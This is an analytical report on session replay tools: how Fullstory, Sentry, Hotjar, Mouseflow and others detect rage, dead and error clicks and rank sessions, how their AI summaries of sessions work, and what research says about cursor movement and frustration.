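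The exemption for selected text exists because browsers select a whole paragraph when a user clicks three times on it. If any click in a group selects text, the whole group is exempt. This sensibly ignores people who are copying a paragraph, but it probably misses some real frustration too. Fullstory's *What are rage clicks?* lists text that looks like a link among the common causes of rage clicks. A visitor who clicks rapidly on such text will usually select a word or a paragraph by accident, so the fork would record no rage click.

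It might not record a dead click either. In another test, a user double-clicks to select a word, and the code must not mark the second click as dead even though the page does nothing.

The remaining tests deal with clicks that get more than one label. If a burst counts as a rage click and any click in it gets no response, the burst is also a dead click, unless the user was entering something in a form. If an error occurs during the burst, the burst is also an error click. One burst can therefore produce three signals, so staff who add up the signals on a page may overestimate how many visitors had trouble there.

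### When a click counts as dead

A rule for dead clicks must settle which elements count, how long the page has to respond and what qualifies as a response.

Sentry detects dead clicks only on buttons, inputs and links. These should respond when clicked, so a dead click on one is good evidence of a fault. But Sentry misses the visitor who clicks on a photograph hoping to enlarge it. Fullstory can detect this because its rule covers clicks and taps on anything, and its guide gives images and link-like text as examples. Datadog defines a dead click as a click on a "static element", which suggests that it too mainly targets things that look clickable but aren't. The kind of dead click determines whether an engineer has to fix a broken button or a designer has to change a misleading picture.

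Sentry counts a click as dead if the page doesn't respond within seven seconds. Fullstory allows "a few seconds", Microsoft's documentation gives the limit as "a reasonable amount of time", and Datadog's gives no limit. If a page responds after five seconds, the click wouldn't count as dead in Sentry but might well in Fullstory. Sentry also calls dead clicks "slow clicks", which is more accurate because the page may still respond after seven seconds.

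The rule also misses visitors who don't wait. Sentry's *Session Replay Troubleshooting for Browser JavaScript* explains that a site may see fewer rage clicks than expected because users give up before the seven seconds have passed. Sentry argues that this makes the remaining ones more valuable, since a person who clicks three times and still waits is probably very frustrated. That may be true, but if a shopper clicks the "Pay" button four times and closes the tab after five seconds, the shop loses a sale and Sentry doesn't record a rage click.

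Most products treat a page change as a response. This test can go wrong in two ways.

Some buttons work without changing the page. Sentry gives "Print" and "Download" buttons as examples and says its software can't reliably detect that a download has begun. A button that plays an audio clip presents the same problem. The software can therefore record a dead click even when a visitor clicks "Download" once and gets the file.

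The opposite mistake occurs on pages that change without user input. If the software accepts any page change as a response, a clock that updates every second makes every click look successful, so clicks on a broken button aren't recorded as dead clicks. Sentry wouldn't record a rage click either, because its rage clicks must first be dead clicks. The published rules don't explain how the products handle such pages. Microsoft's rule for dead clicks is slightly different, requiring that the "visual status" stay the same and that the user not leave the page, but a ticking clock changes the visual status too.

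Even an accurate test for a response reveals little about whether the visitor got what they wanted. In the original checkout visit, the word "Processing" appears a tenth of a second after the click on "Pay", so the click isn't dead, although the payment fails seconds later. A spinning wheel that never stops would also pass the test if the page adds it when the visitor clicks.

### Error clicks

An error click is a click that comes just before a software error. Fullstory counts JavaScript errors in the visitor's browser and errors that the page writes to the browser's console, a log for developers. If a customer turns off console data recording, Fullstory captures no errors. Hotjar's guide describes a simpler filter that finds any session with a JavaScript error, whether or not the visitor clicked something first.

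Most vendors don't define "just before", but Datadog does for Apple mobile apps. The error must occur during the action the tap triggers or within 100 milliseconds after that action ends.

The timing matters because errors also occur for reasons unrelated to the click. Suppose a faulty advertisement on the page causes an error every ten seconds. If the rule accepts any error in the second after a click, about one click in ten will count as an error click by chance. With a window of 100 milliseconds, it will be about one in a hundred. But a short window can miss errors that the click did cause, such as when it starts a server request that fails three seconds later. Datadog's rule handles this fairly well if its software counts the request as part of the action.

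Fullstory concedes in its release post that correlation doesn't prove causation and recommends that staff watch a few of the sessions. An error click makes this good advice easy to follow because the error message often points to the faulty line of code. Error clicks are probably the most useful of the signals for an engineer, but they are less useful as a measure of frustration because many JavaScript errors have no effect that a visitor would notice.

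Many things that upset visitors cause no JavaScript error. A declined card is a normal reply from the bank, and a well-built page displays it without an error. The declined card in the checkout visit therefore produces no error click, no dead click and, since the visitor clicked only once, no rage click.

### Thrashed cursors and quick returns

Fullstory's "thrashed cursor" signal, which works only on desktop websites, detects visitors who move the mouse erratically or in circles. Fullstory suggests that these visitors may be confused, lost or waiting for a page to load. It doesn't publish its detection rule, but a simple version could divide the distance the pointer travelled by the distance between its start and end points. If the pointer travels 3,000 pixels in two seconds and ends 100 pixels from where it started, the ratio is 30. Someone who shakes the mouse to find the pointer on a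 large screen could produce the same ratio. Fullstory advises customers to combine the signal with rage, dead or error clicks, which suggests that thrashing alone is weak evidence of frustration.

Microsoft Clarity flags excessive scrolling, which means more vertical scrolling than the expected average. Because the standard is an average, some visitors will exceed it on almost any site, including a good one with long articles.

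Hotjar calls a quick return to an earlier page a U-turn, and counts one when the user returns directly to the previous address within seven seconds. Dachev's *U-turns* describes a stricter rule at Uxify, another vendor, where the user must go back within five seconds without clicking, scrolling or typing. A visitor who opens a product page, scrolls down to the price and returns after four seconds has made a U-turn under Hotjar's rule but not under Uxify's.

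Clarity calls one sign of frustration a "quick back", but Microsoft publishes no threshold for it and defines it inconsistently. The documentation first describes a click that takes the user to another website, then later describes a return from a new page to the previous one. In a separate article on the quick back, PPC Land points out that the two versions need different fixes, since the first suggests a bad outgoing link and the second a problem with the site's own navigation. Microsoft also promises in the documentation that a future release will adapt the measure to each site. PPC Land found no sign of this by August 2026, almost six years after Clarity's public launch.

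A click that leads away from the site is also harder to measure. Clarity's code doesn't run on other companies' pages, so Clarity measures the time from the click until the user becomes active on the original page again. It can't detect what the user did in between.

A quick back can also be part of a successful visit. People comparing prices may open a product, check its price and return to the list ten times before they buy. PPC Land cites an analysis by RicketyRoo, a marketing agency, in which quick backs tended to come from longer visits where people viewed several pages.

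### False positives and what vendors do about them

The most common false positives come from buttons that people are supposed to click repeatedly. Fullstory's release post and current guide both list "Next" and "Previous" buttons as examples. PPC Land adds carousels, image galleries, sliders and quantity fields, and Insightech adds on-screen calculator buttons.

When Heap's staff listed the elements in their own product with the most rage clicks, the top two were "<" and ">", the arrows that change the month in the date picker. The date picker was working as intended, so an unfiltered list would have misled Heap's designers.

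Fullstory partly defends such results by suggesting that a company may want to reconsider any design that makes users click rapidly and repeatedly to do something common. If a date picker opens on the current month and moves one month at a time, a thirty-year-old entering a date of birth has to click the arrow about 360 times. The button works every time, but the design is still bad. On a calendar for choosing a delivery day next month, the arrows are fine and the rage clicks don't indicate a problem. The rule can't distinguish the two cases, so somebody has to look at the page.

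#### Exclusion lists

Vendors mostly leave it to customers to exclude particular elements. Fullstory lets them mute elements in its settings or by adding a label to the page's code. Fullstory's *Ragehooks* describes one label that makes the software ignore rage clicks on an element and everything inside it. Muting applies only to new sessions. If a shop mutes its carousel in June, the sessions from May keep their false rage clicks, and a chart of the whole year will wrongly show frustration falling.

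Heap's staff filter rage clicks at a later stage. In their charts, they use an event they defined to include all rage clicks except those on "<" and ">". This appears to leave the original records intact, so a mistaken exclusion should be easier to undo.

Sentry's customers can list elements that the software should ignore, such as links whose label contains the word "download". In *Ignore rage/dead clicks from download links* (2023), a discussion on the code-sharing site GitHub, Sentry's developers considered exempting anything labelled "download" or "export" by default, but worried that customers might be unable to turn the exemption off. In November 2023 billyvg, one of the developers, added the exemption to Sentry's own site, left the general default unchanged and closed the discussion.

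By contrast, PostHog's latest default settings ignore repeated clicks on "Next" and "Previous" controls, on "+" and "-" buttons, and in places where people select text. PostHog would therefore not flag the clicks on the "+" button that counted as rage clicks under Datadog's and highlight.io's rules. This is the better choice for most sites, because few customers will draw up an exclusion list before they look at their first results. However, PostHog will also miss rage clicks on a broken "Next" button unless the customer changes the setting. PostHog still recommends watching the replay before treating a rage click as firm evidence of frustration.

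According to PPC Land, Datadog's users have asked for a label that exempts elements from the count. Datadog says dead clicks are "not always cause for alarm" and lists the actions with the most dead clicks so that developers can start with those.

#### When a false positive sets something off

A false rage click in a search result wastes a few minutes of somebody's time, but it can do more harm when it triggers an action. Fullstory's Ragehooks feature sends a message to the site's code whenever a visitor rage clicks, so the site can respond at once, for example by opening a chat window. Fullstory gives the example of a customer at the checkout who can't close a pop-up advertisement. A chat window might save that sale, but it would interrupt a customer who is clicking quickly through a calendar to choose a delivery date. Fullstory recommends excluding such calendars.

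Fullstory suggests that a company could offer a promotional code to visitors who rage click. It warns that a malicious actor can fake the event. A visitor who wanted the code could also trigger the event without faking it, by clicking quickly on the page.

#### Requiring several signals

PPC Land reports that, to reduce noise, Fullstory counts a session as frustrated only when different types of signal occur together. In its own guidance on the thrashed cursor, Fullstory is less strict and recommends combining signals to find the worst experiences.

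If the software recorded both bursts of clicks as rage clicks, a combined rule would sort them correctly. The clicks on the "+" button change the page and cause no error, so they would count only as rage clicks, while the clicks on the broken "Pay" button would also count as dead clicks. Sentry's rule separates the two bursts in the same way, because it counts clicks as rage clicks only if they are also dead clicks.

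A rule that requires more than one signal can miss frustration in patient visitors. If someone clicks a broken "Pay" button once, waits ten seconds and leaves, the software records only a dead click, so it would not flag the session.

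## How does the player lead the viewer to particular moments and sessions?

Session replay players put marks on the progress bar and offer clickable event lists and filters that take viewers to particular moments. Many products also rank sessions, and vendors have more recently added AI language models (such as those behind ChatGPT) that summarise a session and link to the moments they select.

### Marks on the progress bar

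Hotjar puts a small icon on the bar wherever the visitor opened a page or tab, clicked, entered text, resized the window, rage clicked, made a U-turn or answered a survey. It also marks custom events, which the site's developers define. Viewers can hover over an icon to see the event's name.

LogRocket adds coloured lines to the grey shading that shows how active the visitor was. Red lines show errors and failed network requests, and purple lines show when the visitor switched tabs. If the viewer found the session through a search, a green icon marks the event they searched for. LogRocket uses the same red for all errors, so a failed payment request may look the same as a harmless error in an advertisement.

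On 17 June 2025, New Relic added red marks for JavaScript errors, according to its *Enhanced session replay player* (2025). Orange marks show where the page's main content was slow to appear, and a separate icon shows where the page was slow to react to the visitor. When several problems have the same timestamp, New Relic puts a number on the mark. Viewers can also hide the kinds of mark they don't need.

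The number helps when problems occur at exactly the same moment, but marks can also overlap when events are seconds apart. If a half-hour session is shown on a bar 900 pixels wide, a 16-pixel icon covers 32 seconds, almost the whole of the invented checkout visit. Sentry's *Replay Details* describes a timeline with a zoom control for separating such events.

In the checkout visit, Hotjar would mark the opening of the page, the click on "Pay" and the later typing in the card-number field. It would probably not mark the appearance of "Card declined" at 9.4 seconds, because its published list of icons has none for changes to the page. A viewer who jumped from mark to mark would see the visitor click "Pay" and then edit the card number, but could miss the reason. LogRocket would draw a red line only if the shop's server returned the refusal as a failed request rather than an ordinary reply.

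The recorder logs the refusal as a page change, but a general-purpose product cannot easily distinguish it on every site from changes such as "Processing".

### Event lists and jumps

An event list contains much the same information as the marks, with more room for detail. Viewers can click an entry in Hotjar's list to jump to that point, or filter the list by type of action. LogRocket's list also scrolls automatically during playback to stay near the current moment. Viewers can use an entry to open a list of other sessions with the same event.

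LogRocket's list covers only the tab on the screen. Suppose an error occurs in a customer's checkout tab while the customer is reading the delivery terms in another tab. The list won't include the error unless the viewer locks the player to the checkout tab. A viewer who doesn't know this could wrongly conclude that nothing failed.

Hotjar's "Jump start" setting begins playback at the first action that matches the viewer's filters. Someone who filters for rage clicks goes straight to the first one in each session. This saves time, but the cause of a rage click often comes before it. If a visitor leaves a required field empty and rage clicks on "Continue" a minute later, playback begins after the mistake. Hotjar's rewind button goes back ten seconds at a time, so the viewer would have to suspect that they had missed something and press it six times. Starting half a minute before the matching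 action would be a better default for most purposes.

Hotjar also lets viewers "zoom out" from a mark. From a rage click, they can open other recordings with rage clicks on the same element of the same page, or a chart of how often these clicks happen. This is useful because a single session can't show how many visitors a problem affects.

Besides marking events, Microsoft Clarity can divide a recording into short highlights and play them one after another, according to Microsoft's *Inline Player*. It prioritises errors, form entries, "smart events" (actions that Clarity detects automatically or the customer defines) and clicks on buttons, text areas or images "that indicate intent". It leaves out "less significant clicks", but Microsoft doesn't explain how the software identifies them or how many seconds it shows around each event.

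A poor choice of events does more harm in highlights mode than on a marked timeline, because the viewer sees only the selected parts until they return to the full recording. A viewer who ignores a timeline mark can still watch the rest of the session.

### How Hotjar ranks sessions

The simplest way to order sessions is by date. Sentry does this by default, according to its *Replay Page and Filters*, and LogRocket's "Next Session" button moves from newer to older sessions unless the viewer reverses the order. Hotjar also sorted recordings by date until it introduced a relevance ranking from "Very High" to "Very Low".

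Hotjar's *Recordings Playback List Guide* names the inputs to three scores:

- The relevance score uses the session's length, the number of pages and actions, typing, form use, custom events, rage clicks, U-turns and console errors.
- The frustration score uses signals such as rage clicks, U-turns and negative feedback that the visitor leaves during the session.
- The engagement score uses the same factors as the relevance score, but Hotjar's announcement of the feature mentions only session length and the amount of activity.

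Hotjar doesn't publish the weights, so customers can't work out how many U-turns it takes to outrank a console error.

Most of the relevance inputs increase as a visit gets longer, and Hotjar acknowledges that relevant recordings are often longer and contain more actions. Suppose a visitor to an online shop finds a blank page and leaves after eight seconds. The session has one page, no typing and perhaps no clicks, so it would score low on nearly every input, although the shop urgently needs to know about the problem.

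Hotjar asks viewers to rate recordings to improve its relevance score. But viewers can only rate what they watch, and a ranked list leads them to watch sessions near the top. If they never open low-scoring sessions, such as eight-second visits, their ratings can't correct those scores.

Viewers can also affect how long recordings are kept. Clarity normally deletes recordings after 30 days but keeps favourites for up to 13 months, and adding a note to a recording makes it a favourite. Clarity also keeps a small random sample of recordings for the longer period.

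### A score with published weights

Mouseflow, another session replay company, has software that gives points to each "friction event" and ranks sessions by their total, according to its *Friction Events & Score*. Mouseflow's *Comprehensive Guide to Built-In Tags* lists the point values, so anyone can calculate a score by hand.

Two invented visits to an online kitchen shop serve as examples. In the first, the visitor makes two clicks that cause JavaScript errors, clicks a picture of a bank card, which isn't a link, and opens the delivery terms but quickly returns. The visitor then rapidly clicks the broken "Pay" button several times, follows a link to a help page that no longer exists, and leaves. In the second, the visitor looks at nine kettles, returning quickly to the list after each one, and buys the cheapest.

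| Friction event | Points | Visitor who can't pay | Visitor who buys a kettle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-rage | 5 per element | 5 | 0 |
| Click that causes an error | 2 each | 4 | 0 |
| Quick return to the previous page | 2 each | 2 | 18 |
| Speed-browsing (several pages in a short time) | 1 each | 0 | 0 |
| Missing page | 5 each | 5 | 0 |
| Dead click | 1 per element on each page view | 1 | 0 |
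| Total | | 17 | 18 |

The satisfied customer's session ranks above the session of the customer who couldn't pay, and it would score even higher if it counted as speed-browsing. Mouseflow mentions price comparison as a possible reason for quick returns.

The problem is mainly that the score adds up points without accounting for the length of the visit. If the failed visit lasted four minutes and the successful one 20, the failed visit would have 4.25 points a minute and the successful one 0.9. Dividing by time would put these two in the right order, but it would also give a high score to a very short visit with one harmless quick return. A cap on points for repeated quick returns might work better. Mouseflow already limits click-rage to five points per element, however many times the visitor clicks it.

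The declined-card visit scores zero. A visit in which someone clicks the broken "Pay" button once, waits and leaves would also score zero, because Mouseflow counts dead clicks only on things that look clickable but aren't, and excludes real buttons and links.

Customers can fill some of these gaps with custom events. A shop's developer could add ten points whenever the checkout displays a refusal, which would bring the declined-card visit close to the other two. This works well, but only for problems the shop has anticipated.

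### Scores with secret weights

Hotjar customers who move to Contentsquare get a different score. Contentsquare's *What is Frustration score?* describes a decision tree that the company trained on feedback from real users. A decision tree is a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests. Contentsquare publishes the thresholds for most of its signals but not their weights.

The signals include a page that takes at least three seconds to load, five or more hovers over one element, and three or more clicks on the same button. Contentsquare also counts a page view without any clicks, which someone who reads an article and leaves would produce.

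One of Contentsquare's page signals is a period of more than ten seconds without clicks or hovers. Contentsquare treats such a pause as possible evidence of confusion, whereas a player that skips inactivity would skip it. The 28.4-second pause in the checkout visit could therefore raise the page's score. But a visitor who is reading can pause for as long, so the signal is weak unless something else on the page supports it.

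Contentsquare bases a session's score mainly on the scores of its pages, including their average. An average avoids Mouseflow's bias towards long visits but can hide a single serious failure. Suppose pages score from 0 to 100, and a visitor views 19 pages without trouble, each scoring 0, before failing at a checkout page that scores 80. The average is 4. Another visitor whose two pages score 0 and 20 has an average of 10 and would rank higher on that measure. Contentsquare's final order could differ because it also considers how often the visitor went back and forth between pages and how many pages they left almost immediately.

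Fullstory describes a simpler system. Its *Frustrated Sessions* says that a card below every search shows up to ten matching sessions, ranked by number of frustrating events. These events include rage clicks, dead clicks, error clicks and high rates of abandoned forms. Fullstory applies a minimum threshold to reduce false positives but doesn't publish the figure. Its *What's a frustrated session?* says that machine learning finds the most frustrated sessions, but also describes the list as those with the most events. If the final order is a plain count, a session with six rage clicks on a working calendar would rank above one with a single error click that stopped a sale, unless Fullstory's customer had excluded the calendar.

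One Clarity feature looks for groups of visitors instead of individual sessions. Microsoft's *Watch what matters* (2021) gives the example of a company with rage clicks in 23.28% of its sessions. Clarity shows that 51.1% of the rage clicks came from Windows users in India who had followed a link in a promotional email. Staff open a recording from that group and find a broken form field.

The 51.1% doesn't show whether the group's members rage click more often than everyone else, because Microsoft doesn't give the group's share of all sessions. If the group made up 10% of sessions, its members would rage click more than nine times as often per session as everyone else. If it made up 60%, they would rage click less often, and the group would top the list only because it was large. The broken field in the example is real evidence of a fault, but that evidence came from watching a recording.

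### What the language models receive

The newest features are meant to save viewers from watching sessions at all. LogRocket says in *Session Replay for product, design & marketing* that customers can diagnose what happened to a user "without needing to watch their session".

The table compares six of these features. The details come from LogRocket's *Galileo Highlights*, Microsoft's *Grouped Session Insights*, Fullstory's *Ask StoryAI in Session Replay*, Pendo's *Summarize replays with AI (beta)*, PostHog's *Replay Vision*, and Ma and Motgi's *Understand session replays faster with AI summaries and smart chapters*, which covers Datadog. None of these guides includes an accuracy figure.

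| Feature | What the model receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| LogRocket's Galileo Highlights | Up to ten sessions from one user, without redacted fields | A summary of each session and of the whole group, with links to moments |
| Microsoft Clarity | Not stated; the viewer selects recordings or takes the top ten | Findings in plain language, with links to recordings |
| Fullstory's Ask StoryAI | The event list of one session | An overview, key moments, a sentiment rating, and signs of success and frustration |
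| Pendo | Events, frustration signals and sometimes developer errors, without the page's visible text | Up to ten key moments in order |
| Datadog | Not stated | The visitor's intent, actions, trouble and outcome, with labelled chapters on the timeline |
| PostHog's Replay Vision | A sped-up video without inactive periods, and events on request | An answer to the customer's question, a key moment and a judgment of how worth watching the session is |

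Vendors often write that a model "watches" a session, but the word can be misleading. Fullstory uses it for a feature that analyses only the event list. LogRocket's Highlights probably works from events too, although LogRocket says that it sees exactly what a viewer would see, which suggests images. LogRocket's *Galileo AI* explains that Galileo takes in session events to "watch" sessions and write its descriptions of issues.

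Microsoft is the most open about mistakes. Its page about Copilot, Clarity's AI assistant, warns that models like those it uses can misinterpret information or generate incorrect information, and asks customers to report errors with a thumbs-down button. The warning is sensible, but it doesn't help customers estimate how often summaries are wrong.

#### What an event list leaves out

Fullstory's *AI Session Summary API*, a guide for developers who want summaries in their own software, describes the events a model can use. The standard events include page visits, clicks, changes to form fields, errors, frustration signals, and elements that became visible on the screen. Developers can exclude any of these and limit the number of events.

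For the checkout visit, the model might receive a page load, a click on "Pay" and, about 31 seconds later, a change to the card number. A failed payment would be a reasonable inference, but the same events would also fit a visitor who noticed a mistyped digit. The model would have better evidence if the site recorded a refused payment as a visible element or a custom event. Fullstory's sample output mentions an "invalid card number" error, so such messages can apparently reach the model on some sites.

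The settings can also remove evidence that the model needs to follow its instructions. In one of Fullstory's examples, the settings exclude console and network errors to reduce noise and limit the model to the last 200 events, but the instructions are to list the issues the user encountered, including errors. The model could still find clicks that caused errors, but it couldn't report the excluded network errors or anything that happened before the last 200 events.

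The same guide advises developers to ask about observable actions rather than things Fullstory can't detect, such as the user's thoughts. Ask StoryAI's rating of each user's sentiment as positive, mixed or negative fits poorly with this good advice, because the rating describes signals in the log and doesn't measure how the visitor felt. Someone who gives up calmly after one refusal, for example, produces few negative events.

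#### Why PostHog added video

PostHog has published unusually frank details about the weaknesses of event-based summaries. *How we built user behavior analysis with multi-modal LLMs* describes a model that summarized sessions from their event logs. Because the logs contained many software errors, the summaries repeatedly described visitors as failing at everything they tried, when they had done what they came to do and hadn't noticed the errors. Filtering out some of the errors beforehand didn't solve the problem.

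The engineers then made a video clip of about ten seconds around each error that had supposedly stopped the visitor. A second model described the clip, and the software used the description to confirm or reject the problem. PostHog says this works "pretty well" but gives no figures. The check can catch false alarms but not problems the first model missed, because the software makes a clip only when the first model reports a problem.

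Video can show a visitor waiting at a loading screen and leaving, but not the database error that caused the wait. It is also expensive to feed to a model, because providers charge by the token, the unit in which they measure input. At one frame a second and 258 tokens a frame, an hour of video comes to about 929,000 tokens. The engineers therefore cut the inactive parts, which they estimate make up 40–60% of a video or more.

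PostHog's newer Replay Vision gives the model the video first and lets it request events around the moments that matter to its answer. This is probably the best design of the six, because the model can both see the page and look up causes. PostHog advertises that Replay Vision can detect hesitation, but it removes inactive periods before the model sees the video. The model would still see a visitor who hesitates while moving the mouse, but it might miss one who stares at "Card declined" without moving it, depending on PostHog's idle threshold.

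#### Invented and exaggerated details

Providence is an open-source replay tool that uses rrweb. Its *Design Decisions and Challenges* gives examples of incorrect session summaries written by a model. For a session with no network requests, the model praised "consistent successful API requests". In another session, which lasted 16 seconds, the mouse mostly stayed still and then passed over two products, and the model wrote that the user had shown particular interest in both.

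The builders reduced these errors by rewriting the prompt dozens of times, using a stronger model and translating rrweb's numeric codes into words. They used GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, which are now old, and current models very likely produce fewer invented details.

Better models won't remove every problem, because some interpretation happens before the model receives the log. Providence's software turns patterns such as five or more clicks within a second into descriptions such as "User showed signs of frustration with form submission". If the clicks were on a working "+" button, even a perfect model may repeat the mistaken description, because it receives the frustration as a fact.

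Summarisers also have difficulty with long sessions, which are the ones viewers would most like to avoid watching. PostHog's engineers found that, given too much data, a model summarises the beginning and end of a session but misses the middle. Decipher, which also built a summariser on rrweb data, reports trouble when related events are far apart. Both reports concern older models.

Datadog generates a summary only if the session lasts at least 45 seconds and contains at least four user actions. The checkout log ends at 33.5 seconds, so if the visitor left at that point, the session would get no summary. Neither would the session of someone who clicked a broken button once and gave up. These minimums presumably save money on visits where little happened, but many failed visits are also short.

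### Counts, rarity and the viewer's own search

The marks, scores and summaries are all based to some degree on the assumption that an event is important if software can count it, if it is unusual, or if it matches what the viewer searched for. These are reasonable guesses, but they can single out different events.

Counting occurrences favours problems that repeat. LogRocket judges an issue's importance by its impact, its frequency and years of user feedback, and doesn't consider an issue severe until it has occurred three times. This keeps one-off oddities out of the list, but it would also hold back a fault that had double-charged two customers, even though the shop would want to know after the first. PostHog counts each pattern only once per session, so "15 times" means 15 sessions rather than one person repeatedly clicking the same broken button.

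Rarity is a worse guide than frequency to problems that most visitors share. A red mark attracts attention because most of the bar has none. But if nearly every visitor struggles with the same date field, a measure that compares each session with the site's average, as Clarity's does for scrolling, will not single anyone out.

The viewer's search is often the best evidence of what matters, because an engineer looking for a particular error knows what they want. Relying on it becomes a problem when it shapes what other people see. When staff generate a Pendo summary from the replay list, the model uses their active filters as context and focuses on the pages or types of frustration they selected. Pendo then shows colleagues the same summary until somebody regenerates it. A designer could read a summary that an engineer generated while looking for errors and take it for a neutral account of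 the visit.

Searching only for frustration also gives a distorted picture of the site. Providence's builders considered summarising only signs of trouble, but found that this made trends across sessions look negative even when most visits had been neutral. Staff who always start with the highest frustration scores may get the same impression.

A shop that wants to know why sales fail could avoid much of this by filtering by outcome. Hotjar's guide gives the example of visitors who opened the sign-up page in the past seven days but didn't sign up. A similar filter for people who reached the payment page but never saw the order confirmation would find the patient visitor who clicked "Pay" once and left. It would also find the declined-card visit if that visitor left without paying. The filter doesn't show why a payment failed, and on a busy site it may return thousands of sessions, including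 many from people who changed their minds, but staff could watch a random sample. With Jump start on, the declined-card replay should begin as the payment page opens, about nine seconds before the refusal appears, and the viewer will see the refusal if they don't skip the pause.

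## Do these signals find the moments that matter to human users?

The invented visits in earlier sections show how the rules can fail, but measuring how often they fail requires studies of real people. These studies need evidence from outside the log, such as eye tracking or people's ratings of how they felt. The available experiments suggest that cursor movement carries some information about frustration, but too little to judge a single visitor reliably. They also suggest that people often keep reading while the mouse is still. Some serious mistakes produce no signal.

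### Do clicks and cursor movement reveal frustration?

In *How Is Your User Feeling?* (2017), Hibbeln, Jenkins and colleagues frustrated people on purpose and then recorded how they moved the mouse. In the first of three studies, 65 online workers took what they thought was an intelligence test. About half got an unfair version, in which the clock ran while the questions loaded and each question disappeared before they had time to solve it. The software then displayed a result that ranked them below most people. The others got easy questions, no time limit and congratulations.

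Everyone then dragged six four-digit numbers into ascending order. On average, the people who had taken the unfair test moved the cursor 30% farther and 17% more slowly. The researchers think negative emotion makes distractions harder to ignore. They suggest that the hand drifts towards whatever catches the eye, which lengthens the path, and slows down because the brain needs more time to correct the movement.

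In the second study, which was closer to real shopping, the researchers asked 126 American students to find a particular laptop bag on a mock website and pretend to buy it. For 64 of them, the site showed a series of eight-second loading messages before each new page. These students moved the cursor 85% farther than the others and 31% more slowly. A simple statistical model that used only distance and speed put 81.7% of the students in the right group. It correctly identified 52 of the 64 students who faced delays and wrongly flagged 11 of the other 62.

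That accuracy would be much less impressive on a real website, because the researchers had deliberately frustrated half of their students. Suppose 5% of a shop's 10,000 visitors are frustrated and the model makes errors at the same rates. It would find about 406 of the 500 frustrated visitors but also flag about 1,685 of the other 9,500, so only about one flagged visitor in five would be frustrated.

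In the third study, nobody tried to upset the participants. Eighty students in Germany and Hong Kong each completed five tasks on a website where customers choose the features of a Dell laptop or a Volkswagen car. After each task, they rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt on a nine-point scale. The researchers then tried to predict the ratings from cursor distance and speed, and measured success with the out-of-sample R²:

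$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the model's predictions}}{\text{squared error of always guessing the average}}$$

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0. This one scored 0.17 for people it had no earlier data on and 0.05 for tasks it had none on. Guessing the average would typically miss a rating by about 2.2 points, and the model would reduce that error to roughly 2.0 points for new people and 2.1 for new tasks. The result for new tasks is discouraging for replay vendors because their customers keep adding and redesigning pages.

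Hibbeln and colleagues didn't test rage clicks. In the mock shop, they stopped recording while the loading messages were on the screen, which is when an impatient visitor would be most likely to click repeatedly. Their participants were mostly young adults, and they studied only tasks with a definite goal, so the results may not apply to people who are just browsing.

University and public research grants paid for much of the work, and the researchers thank no replay vendor for funding. But one of them, Jenkins, had a commercial interest in the method. BYU News, Brigham Young University's news service, reports that a local start-up holds the licence to Jenkins's patented technology.

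#### When slow movement means success

The experiments only partially support the "thrashed cursor" signal. Fullstory's *The complete guide to fixing customer frustration online* suggests that rapid cursor movement can mean the user is getting exasperated. Frustrated people in the experiments moved the cursor along longer paths, but more slowly. An average over a whole task could still hide a few seconds of rapid shaking. In the third study, cursor movement was also not significantly linked to how calm or agitated people said they were.

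Research on web searches makes speed even harder to interpret. Huang, White and Dumais (2011), in *No Clicks, No Problem*, recorded cursor movements during 366,473 Bing searches by Microsoft employees. They picked out 859 searches that were short questions and led to no clicks. One of the researchers checked the text of the results the cursor had rested on and found the answer there in 184 cases (21%). These searchers probably got what they wanted without clicking.

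The table compares their cursor movements with those in the first two emotion experiments.

| Situation | Average cursor path | Average cursor speed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting numbers after a fair test | 8,337 pixels | 180 pixels a second |
| Sorting numbers after an unfair test | 10,872 pixels | 150 pixels a second |
| Mock shop without delays | 6,540 pixels | 173 pixels a second |
| Mock shop with delays | 12,131 pixels | 120 pixels a second |
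| Search, answer probably seen | 1,084 pixels | 104 pixels a second |
| Search, answer probably not seen | 1,521 pixels | 125 pixels a second |

Slow movement was associated with frustration in the experiments but with success in the searches, probably because people slow down to read an answer they have found. A product that treated slow movement as frustration would therefore flag many satisfied readers. Path length is more consistent, since longer paths were associated with the worse outcome in all three comparisons. But path length also depends on where the page's buttons are, so a product would need to compare visitors who did the same task on the same page.

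The search figures depend on one researcher's judgement of whether the page contained the answer, because nobody asked the searchers. *Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements* (Brückner, Arapakis and Leiva, 2020) used data from people who had reported their own experience. Each participant had searched Yahoo to answer a question, such as how old Brad Pitt is, and an information box on the results page often contained the answer. The researchers counted a search without clicks as successful if the person noticed the box and rated its usefulness at least four out of five. By this standard, 77 of the 107 searches succeeded.

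The researchers then trained neural networks to tell successful searches from failed ones by their cursor movements. The best network had an AUC of 0.63, meaning that given one search of each kind, it would identify which was which about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That score is probably a little optimistic, because the researchers tried 36 combinations of settings and highlighted the best. The networks had only 30 failed searches to train on, so a larger study might do better.

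#### The vendors' evidence on clicks

These experiments concern cursor movement, but the best-known frustration signals are based on clicks. Fullstory's evidence for rage clicks comes from its customers. At Appcues, a software company, new users repeatedly clicked a submit button because the server was slow and the text on the page was confusing. SpanishDict, a language website, found visitors rapidly clicking verb conjugations, so it made clicking those words bring up their pronunciations and meanings. Both discoveries were useful, but the SpanishDict visitors may have been curious rather than angry.

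Fullstory also reports that Flight Centre, a travel company, lost 22% fewer bookings after it used replays and developer tools to find and fix errors. Fullstory mentions no comparison group, so other changes at Flight Centre or in the travel market may account for some of the improvement. Even if the fixes caused the whole decrease, the figure doesn't separate the contribution of rage clicks from that of ordinary error reports.

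Customer stories show that rage clicks sometimes help teams find real faults. They can't show how many rage clicks revealed no fault or how many frustrated visitors never clicked rapidly. To measure those errors, a vendor could ask a random sample of visitors how their visit went and compare the answers with the signals. This shouldn't be difficult for a company like Hotjar, whose player already marks survey answers on the timeline.

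Fullstory's guide also reports an average of 308 error clicks per 1,000 sessions and calls this a sign of "significant user frustration". That is a poor interpretation, because the same guide says users may not notice the error. One session can also contain many error clicks, so the figure doesn't mean that 31% of sessions had one.

### Are pauses empty?

Eye tracking provides the strongest evidence that people keep working when the mouse stops. *User See, User Point* (Huang, White and Buscher, 2012) recorded where 36 people looked while they completed 32 search tasks each. On the results pages, pauses in cursor movement of at least a second made up 58.8% of the time. The researchers suggest that people spent these pauses looking through the page, reading or thinking.

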